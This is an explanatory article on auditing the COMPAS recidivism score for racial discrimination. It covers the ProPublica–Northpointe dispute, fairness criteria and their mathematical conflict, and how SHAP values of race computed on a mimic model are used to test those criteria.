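# Auditing a black-box recidivism model for group discrimination with the SHAP values of a protected attribute

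## What is a recidivism score, and what would it mean for one to discriminate?

Recidivism is a return to crime after an earlier arrest or conviction. A recidivism score estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend, usually within a set period such as two years. Developers look for features that were associated with reoffending in past cases, such as age and criminal record, and give each a weight. Courts, prisons and probation services in the United States use the scores when deciding whom to release before trial, how to sentence and how closely to supervise. Because a score can affect whether someone is jailed, journalists and researchers have investigated whether particular tools treat racial groups unequally.

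One kind of audit examines a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that should not be a ground for discrimination. The auditor uses a technique called SHAP to calculate how much that attribute raised or lowered each person's score, then compares the amounts between groups. Researchers have tried this mainly on data about one commercial tool, COMPAS. The two sides in the dispute over COMPAS agreed on most of the numbers but reached opposite conclusions about whether it discriminated, so an auditor needs to define "discriminate" before testing for it.

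### COMPAS

Northpointe, a US company that now trades as Equivant, makes COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe (2012) described the tool as support for decisions about placing offenders in the community, to be used alongside professional judgment. Its use spread well beyond that. *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, found risk scores in use at every stage of the justice system, from setting bond in Fort Lauderdale to sentencing in nine states. Tim Brennan, a Northpointe founder, had testified in a Wisconsin case that he did not design the software for sentencing.

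The score runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest risk. It is based on a questionnaire of 137 items. The defendant answers some of them, and staff fill in others from criminal records. The items cover topics such as whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but they don't include race.

Northpointe has published only an outline of the calculation. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), the software groups items into subscales such as criminal involvement and substance abuse, adds these to two age variables to get a raw score, and converts the raw score to a 1-to-10 scale by comparison with a local population. Many of the 137 items play no part in a given score. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports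 that the scale for violent reoffending uses at most 26. The weights remain secret, and attempts to reconstruct them from public data disagree. COMPAS is therefore a black box to outside auditors, who can see its scores but not how it calculates them.

A score can discriminate even if the questionnaire doesn't ask about race. Other items can act as proxies, which carry information about race because they are correlated with it. Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without such items, including poverty, joblessness and social marginalization. He said that omitting them reduces accuracy.

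### The Broward County data and the dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the investigation's method. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They then checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75 per cent.

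A person counted as having reoffended if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years of the score. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. "Reoffending" in these data therefore always means a recorded arrest, so it excludes undetected offences and includes arrests of innocent people.

ProPublica's main sample has 6,172 people, of whom 2,809 reoffended within two years. It includes 3,175 Black and 2,103 White defendants, and later studies often keep only these 5,278, as *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) does. For each person, the file lists age, sex, race as the sheriff's office recorded it, the number of prior offences, whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour, the COMPAS score, and whether the person reoffended. It doesn't include the questionnaire answers on work, education and drug use.

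ProPublica compared errors on a somewhat larger set of 7,214 people, since that analysis did not need the details of each case. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters grouped medium and high together as "higher risk" and counted who reoffended.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share rated higher-risk among people who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
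| False negative rate: share rated low-risk among people who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value: share who reoffended among people rated higher-risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled higher-risk, while White defendants who reoffended had more often been labelled low-risk. The choice of cut-off does not explain these differences. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high-risk, the false positive rate was 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for White defendants, a threefold difference.

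Northpointe rejected the conclusion and pointed to the last row of the table. Among people whom COMPAS rated higher-risk, roughly the same share of each group reoffended, so the label meant about the same thing for both groups. The rates were also similar at each score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016) noted in the *Washington Post* that 60 per cent of White defendants and 61 per cent of Black defendants who scored a seven reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar case in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

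ProPublica answered that this is the judge's perspective, and that the tool looks different to defendants it wrongly labeled as future criminals. Both sides' arithmetic was correct, and they used the same counts. ProPublica grouped defendants by outcome and compared their scores, while the other side grouped them by score and compared their outcomes.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in the data. The reporters had applied the two-year cut-off to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. This raises the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent and changes the positive predictive values. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding holds up better after the correction than the figures in Northpointe's reply do.

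### Three criteria

A higher COMPAS score means higher risk, so a low score is better for the defendant. The formulas below reverse this, so that a higher model output, Ŷ, is better for the defendant. For a binary rating, Ŷ = 1 means low-risk and Ŷ = 0 means higher-risk. Y is the actual outcome, with Y = 1 if the person later reoffended and Y = 0 if they did not. A is the protected attribute, with groups a and b.

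Demographic parity requires the output to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For a two-way rating, each group must receive the low-risk rating equally often:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equality of opportunity asks for the same thing only among people who did not reoffend:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Equalized odds adds the matching condition for people who did reoffend, so the equation has to hold for both values of y:

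P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The second and third criteria come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). Its running example is lending, where the people entitled to equal treatment are those who would repay. In recidivism prediction, they are the people who do not reoffend, and Mase and colleagues define equality of opportunity in the same way. Equality of opportunity therefore requires equal false positive rates across groups, and equalized odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates.

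All three criteria extend from a two-way rating to a full score. Independence then has to hold for the whole distribution of scores, which is a stronger requirement because independence at one cut-off does not guarantee it at others. Hardt and colleagues point out that a score that meets equalized odds also meets it at any cut-off a court might choose.

A small table of invented counts shows how the criteria come apart. Each group has 100 people.

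| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low-risk | 40 | 56 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher-risk | 10 | 14 |
| Reoffended, rated low-risk | 15 | 15 |
| Reoffended, rated higher-risk | 35 | 15 |

Demographic parity compares the share of each whole group that received a low-risk rating. That share is 55 of 100 in group a and 71 of 100 in group b, so the model fails. Equality of opportunity compares only the people who did not reoffend. Of these, 40 of 50 in group a and 56 of 70 in group b received a low-risk rating, which is 80 per cent in both, so the model passes. Equalized odds also compares the people who reoffended. Of these, 15 of 50 in group a and 15 of 30 in group b received a low-risk rating, which is 30 per cent against 50 per cent, so the model fails.

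Auditors usually report the size of the gap rather than just a pass or fail. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025), a paper on auditing methods, defines each criterion as an absolute difference between groups and uses the larger of the two differences for equalized odds. By these measures, the invented model has gaps of 0.16 for demographic parity, 0 for equality of opportunity and 0.20 for equalized odds.

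The same calculations on ProPublica's counts show that COMPAS fails all three criteria. It rated 41 per cent of Black defendants and 65 per cent of White defendants as low-risk. Among those who did not reoffend, the figures were 55 and 77 per cent, and among those who did, they were 28 and 48 per cent.

How much such a failure matters depends on the criterion. Demographic parity has few defenders in this setting. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. They also object that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups' true outcomes differ. In the invented table, a model that predicted every outcome correctly would rate 50 people in group a and 70 in group b as low-risk, so it would fail demographic parity.

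The two criteria that use outcomes avoid that problem, but they treat recorded reoffending as actual reoffending. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, some people are recorded as reoffending because of that difference in policing, and a model can satisfy equalized odds while reproducing the skew in the records. This objection does not apply to demographic parity, which does not use recorded outcomes.

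### Why a score cannot match on everything

The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe has a mathematical core, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out in one line. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. Then, within any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

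The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the model correctly rates pN(1 − FNR) of them higher-risk. These correct ratings make up a share PPV of all higher-risk ratings, so there are pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing this by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, only the first factor on the right-hand side differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose again that each group has 100 people, with 50 reoffending in group a and 30 in group b, and that PPV is 60 per cent and FNR 40 per cent in both. In group a, the model rates 30 of the 50 reoffenders as higher-risk. Those 30 must be 60 per cent of all higher-risk ratings, so there are 50 such ratings and 20 are mistaken. The false positive rate is therefore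 20 out of 50 non-reoffenders, or 40 per cent. In group b, the model rates 18 of the 30 reoffenders as higher-risk, so there are 30 such ratings and 12 are mistaken. The false positive rate is 12 out of 70 non-reoffenders, or about 17 per cent.

If the error rates are made equal, the groups differ on other measures instead. A model with an FPR of 20 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent in both groups meets equalized odds. But its higher-risk rating is correct 75 per cent of the time in group a (30 of 40) and 56 per cent of the time in group b (18 of 32), so a judge would have to know the defendant's group to interpret the rating correctly. The model also fails demographic parity, with 60 low-risk ratings in group a and 68 in group b. When reoffending rates differ between groups, a model can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if it gives reoffenders and non-reoffenders the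 low-risk rating equally often, which means the rating carries no information about reoffending.

The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the model makes no errors. Neither was true in Broward County. In Chouldechova's version of the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. ProPublica's faulty cut-off inflates these rates, but the argument depends only on their being different. Some imbalance in COMPAS's errors was therefore unavoidable once its higher-risk label implied the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

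So the gap in false positive rates in ProPublica's table does not prove that the designers used race or were careless. The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova shows that, under a simple policy in which a higher-risk rating brings a longer penalty, the average difference in penalty between the groups' non-reoffenders is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the rating added twelve months, then on ProPublica's figures Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months more than their White counterparts. The identity does not settle whether that difference is unjust or who is responsible for it.

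### Access to the model, and the law

An auditor can check all three criteria without seeing the formula, because the tests need only the outputs, the outcomes and each person's group. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious". They also prove that two models can produce identical counts in different ways, one of which looks fair and the other not, and that no oblivious test can distinguish them. To learn how race or its proxies entered a score, an auditor needs the model itself or some substitute for it.

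Vendors seldom disclose how they calculate their scores. The best-known case is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the trial judge cited his high COMPAS scores when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose weighting Northpointe, the vendor, treats as a trade secret. The court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the answers listed in his report and bring other evidence against the result. But it ruled that scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required every presentence report that contains a score to warn the judge that the weighting is secret and that some studies question whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders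 as higher-risk. Northpointe has since replied to critics that the agencies using COMPAS can see its full workings, but, as Rudin and colleagues observe, defendants do not have that access.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that an auditor who can only query a model will also get a wrong fairness estimate if the queries do not resemble the people on whom the owner uses it. They trained an income model on data from California and tested it with people from other states. The estimated gap in demographic parity was off by 0.13 on average, when the true gap was 0.01.

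The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin rules in place. Law elsewhere in the country has tended to encourage risk assessment. The Wisconsin court listed Kentucky, Ohio and Pennsylvania among the states whose statutes already called for it at sentencing, and Congress extended it to every federal prisoner with the First Step Act of 2018. The European Union is more restrictive. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit an offence solely from profiling or personality traits, except for tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about criminal activity. The Act classifies other tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, and sets requirements for their data quality, documentation and human oversight.

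## How is the contribution of race to one score calculated?

SHAP analyses one person's score, whereas the three criteria compare whole groups. It divides the score among the features the model used, such as age, prior offences and race. The share assigned to race is the contribution of race to that person's score.

Dividing a score among features is hard because the features interact. Suppose a model lowers the scores of Black defendants, and lowers them more for those with many prior offences. The share of a low score attributed to race then depends on whether the auditor accounts for race before or after prior offences.

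### An average over orders

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the similar problem in game theory of how to divide a profit fairly among people who earned it together. If the members of a firm joined one at a time, each could receive the amount by which the profit rose when they joined. That amount would depend on the order of joining, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted the idea to predictive models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The features replace the members, and the model's output replaces the profit.

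Write M for the number of features, S for any set of features that leaves out race, and v(S) for the output the model would give on average if only the features in S were known. The contribution of race is

φ(race) = Σ over all S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and race) − v(S) ]

The bracket on the right is the change in the output when race joins the features in S. The fraction in front is a weight, which Laberge and Pequignot (2022) explain in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* as the share of all M! feature orders in which the features in S come first and race comes directly after them. For example, ProPublica's file has five features that could serve as inputs: age, sex, race, number of priors and type of charge. These have 120 possible orders. If S contains only age and sex, they come before race and the other two features come after it in 2 × 2 = 4 of those orders, so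 the weight is 4/120. Race can join 16 different combinations of features, and their weights add up to 1.

Shapley proved that only this average has a certain set of properties. One of them is that the contributions of all the features add up to the person's prediction minus the average prediction:

f(x) − φ₀ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the person's prediction and φ₀ is the average prediction over the data. The equation holds because the steps start at the average and end at the person's prediction in every order. The contributions therefore have the same unit as the output, and an auditor can read the contribution of race as the part of the prediction's difference from the average that race accounts for.

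A feature the model ignores gets a contribution of zero, which is the most important property for a discrimination audit. If race never changes the output, every right-hand bracket in the formula is zero, and so is their average. A non-zero contribution is therefore evidence that the model used the race column. This guarantee depends on how the auditor removes features, and it holds under the method described below.

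Shapley's proof also requires symmetry and linearity. Symmetry means that two features get equal contributions if they change the output equally when added to any combination of the other features. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two small models of disease risk to show why contributions should be averaged over all orders. Model A gives a risk of 80 to people with both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10 points, so cough matters more in B. An older technique, the Saabas method, uses only the order in which the model checks the features. For a patient with both symptoms, it credits cough with 40 points in model A but only 25 in model B.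 Averaging over both orders gives 30 and 35, which correctly shows that cough matters more in B. An auditor who used a single order could likewise conclude that race mattered less in a model that relied on it more.

### Removing a feature

The formula needs the model's output when some features are unknown, but most models cannot run with blanks. SHAP fills the blanks with other people's values. Chen, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*, describe the calculation as a series of hybrids. The auditor keeps the defendant's own values for the features in S, copies the remaining values from another person in a background dataset, and runs the model on the mixture. Repeating this with everyone in the background data and averaging the outputs gives v(S):

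v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The lowercase x stands for the defendant's own values, and the capital X for values drawn from the background dataset without regard to the defendant's other features. If the defendant is 19 and the auditor removes the number of priors, the replacement values come from everyone in that dataset, including 60-year-olds with long records.

Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP replaces missing features with values typical of people who resemble the defendant. This is difficult to compute, so they suggested ignoring the correlations between features as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation is the better definition. The aim is to learn what the model does with an input, which requires changing that input and leaving the others alone. The correlation between race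 and prior arrests in Broward County is a fact about the county, not the model. Taking correlations into account can also assign a contribution to a feature that the model ignores. The two approaches agree only when the features are independent of one another.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented model with two features, race (A) and many priors (P). Each feature is 0 or 1 and evenly split, and the two are independent, so each of the four combinations contains a quarter of the population. A higher score is better for the defendant.

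| | Few priors (P = 0) | Many priors (P = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A = 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average score is 0.475. A defendant with A = 1 and P = 1 has a score of 0.2. With only race known, half of the replacement values for priors are 0 and half are 1, so the expected output is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4. With only priors known, the expected output is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3.

Race and priors can be added in two orders. If race comes first, it moves the output from 0.475 to 0.4, a change of −0.075, and priors then move it from 0.4 to 0.2, a change of −0.2. If priors come first, they move it from 0.475 to 0.3, a change of −0.175, and race then moves it from 0.3 to 0.2, a change of −0.1. The contribution of race is the average of −0.075 and −0.1, which is −0.0875. The contribution of priors is the average of −0.2 and −0.175, which is −0.1875. The two contributions sum to −0.275, the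 total change in the output from 0.475 to 0.2.

The same steps give the contributions for the other three kinds of defendant.

| Defendant | Score | Contribution of race | Contribution of priors | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, P = 0 | 0.7 | +0.0625 | +0.1625 | +0.225 |
| A = 1, P = 0 | 0.6 | −0.0625 | +0.1875 | +0.125 |
| A = 0, P = 1 | 0.4 | +0.0875 | −0.1625 | −0.075 |
| A = 1, P = 1 | 0.2 | −0.0875 | −0.1875 | −0.275 |

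Race contributes different amounts to the scores of people in the same group, because in this model it matters more for people with many priors. An audit can therefore compare a distribution of contributions for each group, not just one number.

The contribution is also smaller than the effect of changing the defendant's race. The defendant in the bottom row would score 0.4 with A = 0 instead of A = 1, a gain of 0.2, but race contributes only −0.0875. This is because SHAP compares the defendant with the whole population, half of which also has A = 1. Race contributes −0.15 against a background person with A = 0 and few priors, −0.2 against one with A = 0 and many priors, and 0 against each of the two kinds of people with A = 1, whose race is the same as the defendant's. The average of these four figures is −0.0875.

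The race contributions of the two defendants with many priors differ by 0.175, which is also less than the full 0.2. The remaining 0.025 appears in the priors column, because many priors raise the score more when A = 1, and the Shapley value splits this joint effect between the two features.

Race's contribution also depends on the composition of the background data. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value. Suppose being Black has a coefficient of −0.2 and 60 per cent of the background population is Black, as in ProPublica's sample of Black and White defendants. Race then contributes −0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.08 for each Black defendant and −0.2 × (0 − 0.6) = +0.12 for each White defendant. With an evenly split background, the figures would be −0.10 and +0.10. The gap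 between the groups is 0.20 in both cases, but the contributions for the larger group are always closer to zero.

### From a black box to a mimic model

Using hybrids requires an auditor to run the model on made-up people, which outsiders cannot do with COMPAS. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) proposed the audit that compares contributions of race between groups in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*. They examine a mimic model instead of COMPAS itself.

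The auditor first collects the black box's outputs. If the vendor offers a query interface, the auditor submits the features of every person in the dataset and records the scores. For COMPAS, auditors have to use scores that Broward County had already issued. Jain and colleagues took the mimic approach from Tan, Caruana and colleagues' *Distill-and-Compare* (2018). Tan, Caruana and colleagues designed their version for audits without query access, so it needs only a file that pairs people's features with the scores they received.

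The next step is to train the mimic on those pairs. Its target is the black box's output and not whether the person went on to reoffend, which would produce a rival risk model instead of an imitation. Training reduces a measure of error, and the choice of measure depends on the kind of output. For numerical scores it is the mean squared error,

(1/T) Σ (S_t − Ŝ_t)²

where T is the number of people, S_t is the black box's score for person t, and Ŝ_t is the mimic's. A mimic that predicts 5 for someone whose score is 7 incurs an error of 4, and one that predicts 6 incurs an error of 1. If the black box returns only a class, such as "low-risk", the usual measure is cross-entropy. The mimic gives each class a probability, and the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the class the black box chose. A probability of 0.9 for the right class costs 0.11, while a probability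 of 0.1 costs 2.30, so training punishes confident mistakes most.

Jain and colleagues built their COMPAS mimic as a classifier, with a low COMPAS score as the favourable class. Its AUC was 0.83, so given one random person whom COMPAS rated low-risk and one whom it did not, the mimic gives the low-risk person the higher output about 83 per cent of the time. Because scores of 5 and 10 both count as not low, the classifier discards the difference between them, which a mimic trained on the full scale would keep.

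Finally, the auditor calculates SHAP values for every person using the mimic instead of the black box, and keeps the ones for race. These values describe the mimic, and *Rule of Thumb* (2026) warns that they may not accurately describe the black box.

### TreeSHAP

Jain and colleagues trained their mimic with XGBoost, a software library for boosted trees. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as having more than three priors, to sort people into final groups called leaves, and it assigns the same output to everyone in a leaf. A boosted model adds the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

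Calculating Shapley values directly becomes impractical as features are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Five features have 32 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, calculates exact Shapley values for tree models without listing the combinations. It works down each tree, tracking what proportion of the combinations of each size would reach each branch, and converts these proportions into contributions at the leaves. Because Shapley values are linear, it can treat each tree separately and add up the results. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. The direct calculation grows with T × L × 2^M, where M is the number of features. In their test, explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took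 0.08 seconds.

TreeSHAP has two versions that remove features differently. The interventional version builds hybrids of the scored case and cases from a background dataset, as in the worked example. The path-dependent version needs no background data. When a tree splits on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, report that the path-dependent version is more widely used, although it can give different contributions for two trees that make identical predictions. It is also the default when users supply no background data, according to the SHAP library's current documentation. An auditor who wants a guarantee that an ignored feature gets zero therefore needs to supply background data. The documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen cases.

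Boosted trees are a common choice for mimics partly because TreeSHAP is fast. It also avoids the noise that general-purpose methods add to every contribution by estimating Shapley values from samples. Trees can also imitate many kinds of model. In the worked example, race lowers the score by 0.1 for people with few priors and by 0.2 for people with many. Trees learn this pattern from the data, without the extra term that a designer would have to add to a linear model. Boosted trees also tend to be accurate on tabular data. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) found that they outperformed linear models and neural networks on three medical datasets.

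Later work has mainly made the calculation faster. Wettenstein and colleagues' algorithm computes the same path-dependent values as TreeSHAP and replaces it in XGBoost releases after 3.2.0. In their tests on an ordinary processor, it ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP.

### Probabilities or log-odds

A contribution has the same unit as the model output being explained, which for an XGBoost classifier can be log-odds or a probability. XGBoost adds up the outputs of its trees to get the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then converts the total into a probability p. Probabilities of 20, 50 and 80 per cent correspond to log-odds of −1.39, 0 and 1.39. SHAP explains the log-odds by default. To get contributions in probabilities, the user has to request them and choose the interventional version of SHAP.

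A race contribution of 0.05 has a very different effect in probability than in log-odds. In probability, it adds five percentage points. In log-odds, it raises a probability of 50 per cent to only 51.2 per cent, and one of 95 per cent to 95.2 per cent.

No fixed formula converts contributions between the probability and log-odds scales, because the log-odds scale stretches differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. The auditor therefore has to repeat the whole calculation. If the four scores in the worked example are probabilities, converting them to log-odds and recalculating changes the race contribution for the defendant with A = 1 and P = 1 from −0.0875 to −0.42.

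The choice of unit, log-odds or probability, can change conclusions as well as magnitudes. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied simple models with two independent features. In log-odds, a feature's contribution depended only on its own value. In probabilities, it also depended on the other feature's value and on how widely both features varied. For some people, switching units changed the sign of a contribution or which feature was most important. In an audit, a model could therefore subtract the same amount from every Black defendant's log-odds, yet the race contributions in probabilities would vary and be largest for people whose scores are near the middle. If reoffenders and non-reoffenders have different scores, their race contributions in probabilities would differ, even though race has the same effect on log-odds in both groups. *Explaining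 a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also reports that the ranking of features changed with the unit.

The contributions of a mimic trained on the 1-to-10 scores are in score points, with the sign reversed because a higher COMPAS score is worse for the defendant. For other mimics, readers need to know which unit the auditor used. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that contributions have meaning only relative to such choices, and that every study should report them. Jain and colleagues state neither the unit of their COMPAS contributions nor the version of TreeSHAP. The contributions in a made-up example in their paper add up to a score of 0.9, which suggests probabilities, but the software's default for their type of model is log-odds.

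## How are the three fairness criteria tested, and what did the tests find on the COMPAS data?

TreeSHAP computes the contribution of race for each defendant, which gives the auditor several thousand numbers. In December 2020, Jain and colleagues proposed a way to use these numbers to test each of the three fairness criteria. Their tests use the contribution of race, each person's racial group and, for two of the criteria, whether the person reoffended. They don't use the contributions of any other feature, such as age or prior offences.

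### One test for each criterion

For demographic parity, the auditor takes the size of each person's race contribution, ignores its sign, and averages over all N people:

mean absolute contribution = (1/N) Σ |φ(race)|

Jain and colleagues reason that if the output is independent of race, race should neither raise nor lower anyone's prediction. A mean absolute contribution well above zero therefore counts as a violation. The test uses absolute values because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel out. In the previous section's worked example, the race contributions of the four kinds of defendant were +0.0625, −0.0625, +0.0875 and −0.0875. Their average is zero, but their mean absolute value is 0.075.

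To test equality of opportunity, the auditor keeps only the people who did not reoffend, divides them by race, and compares the two groups' distributions of contributions. The model passes if the distributions are similar, even if the contributions are large. Equalized odds also requires the model to pass the same comparison among the people who did reoffend.

| Criterion | What the output must be independent of | What Jain and colleagues check |
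|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Race | Whether the mean absolute contribution of race is close to zero |
| Equality of opportunity | Race, among people who did not reoffend | Whether the race contributions of Black and White non-reoffenders have similar distributions |
| Equalized odds | Race, among non-reoffenders and also among reoffenders | The same, and whether the distributions are also similar among reoffenders |

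Jain and colleagues judge whether a result is "close to zero" or "similar" by comparing it with the result they get after shuffling the race values. They set no fixed threshold for either term.

A more direct way to test demographic parity is to compare the groups' predictions. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) lists several statistics that researchers have used for this, including the Wasserstein distance. Jain and colleagues apply the same kind of comparison to only one component of the prediction, the SHAP value of race. This separates the effect of the race column from the effects of other inputs, such as prior offences, and gives the direction and size of that effect for each person.

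### The Wasserstein distance

The tests for equality of opportunity and equalized odds measure how far apart two distributions are. Jain and colleagues report the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that values must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

For single numbers such as race contributions, the cheapest way to move the values is to keep them in order. The lowest value in one group moves to the lowest in the other, the second-lowest to the second-lowest, and so on. If both groups have n people, the distance is

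W = (1/n) Σ |a₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎|

where a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values in groups a and b.

Suppose three White defendants have race contributions of 0.07, 0.01 and 0.04, and three Black defendants have −0.05, 0.02 and −0.06. Sorting each group and pairing the values gives:

| Rank | White | Black | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
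| Highest | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The Wasserstein distance is (0.07 + 0.09 + 0.05)/3 = 0.07. The difference between the group averages, 0.04 and −0.03, is also 0.07. The two figures are equal whenever one group has the higher value at every rank.

The Wasserstein distance and the difference between the group averages can differ when the groups have different spreads. If the White contributions were −0.03, 0 and 0.03 and all three Black contributions were 0, both averages would be zero, but the Wasserstein distance would be (0.03 + 0 + 0.03)/3 = 0.02. The distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it suits a criterion based on statistical independence.

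Real groups rarely have the same number of people, so the auditor pairs values by percentile instead of by rank. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) prove in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* that the average gap between matching percentiles is the Wasserstein distance for one-dimensional data. The widely used Python library SciPy has a function that calculates this distance, *wasserstein_distance*, which accepts two lists of different lengths.

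The distance has the same unit as the contributions, so if they are measured in probability, a distance of 0.07 means seven percentage points. Jain and colleagues also suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how probable each value is in the two groups. The divergence doesn't share the contributions' unit, and it becomes infinite if one group has values that never occur in the other. If race raised every White defendant's output and lowered every Black defendant's, the divergence would be infinite however large or small the effect of race was.

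### The results for COMPAS

Jain and colleagues prepared the Broward County data the same way ProPublica did, then applied the tests to their XGBoost mimic, which predicts whether COMPAS gave a person a low score.

| Measure | Result for race |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute contribution, everyone | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein distance between Black and White defendants who did not reoffend | 0.100 |
| Wasserstein distance between Black and White defendants who reoffended | 0.110 |

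With shuffled race, all three figures were about 0.01. Jain and colleagues concluded that the model violated all three criteria.

The contributions formed two clusters. Being White raised the output, making a low COMPAS score more likely, and being Black lowered it. ProPublica had found an effect in the same direction with logistic regression, a simpler model. In that analysis, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score than White defendants of the same sex and age group with the same number of priors, type of charge and later record of reoffending.

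Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, also found that race contributed negatively for Black defendants and positively for White defendants in the Broward County data. Their result shows that a model trained to predict rearrest in these data can use race in the same direction, but it doesn't replicate the audit of the COMPAS mimic because their model didn't predict the COMPAS score.

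By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS rated White defendants low-risk more often than Black defendants, by 21 percentage points among non-reoffenders and 20 among reoffenders. If the contributions are in probabilities and the mimic reproduces these gaps, the distances imply that the race column accounts for roughly half of each gap. The other features account for the rest, because Black and White defendants in the data differ in age and criminal record. The COMPAS questionnaire has no race item, so this division describes the mimic, not COMPAS's own calculation.

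### What the paper leaves unclear

Jain and colleagues don't say whether their contributions are in probabilities or log-odds, but ProPublica's regression allows a rough check. It estimated the difference between Black and White defendants at 0.477 in log-odds, which is about 12 percentage points when the chance of a low score is 50 per cent and about 7 when it is 80 per cent. The distances of 0.100 and 0.110 that Jain and colleagues report are therefore close to ProPublica's estimate if they are in probabilities, but less than a quarter of it if they are in log-odds. The comparison is not conclusive, because ProPublica controlled for later reoffending and Jain and colleagues don't list the features their mimic used.

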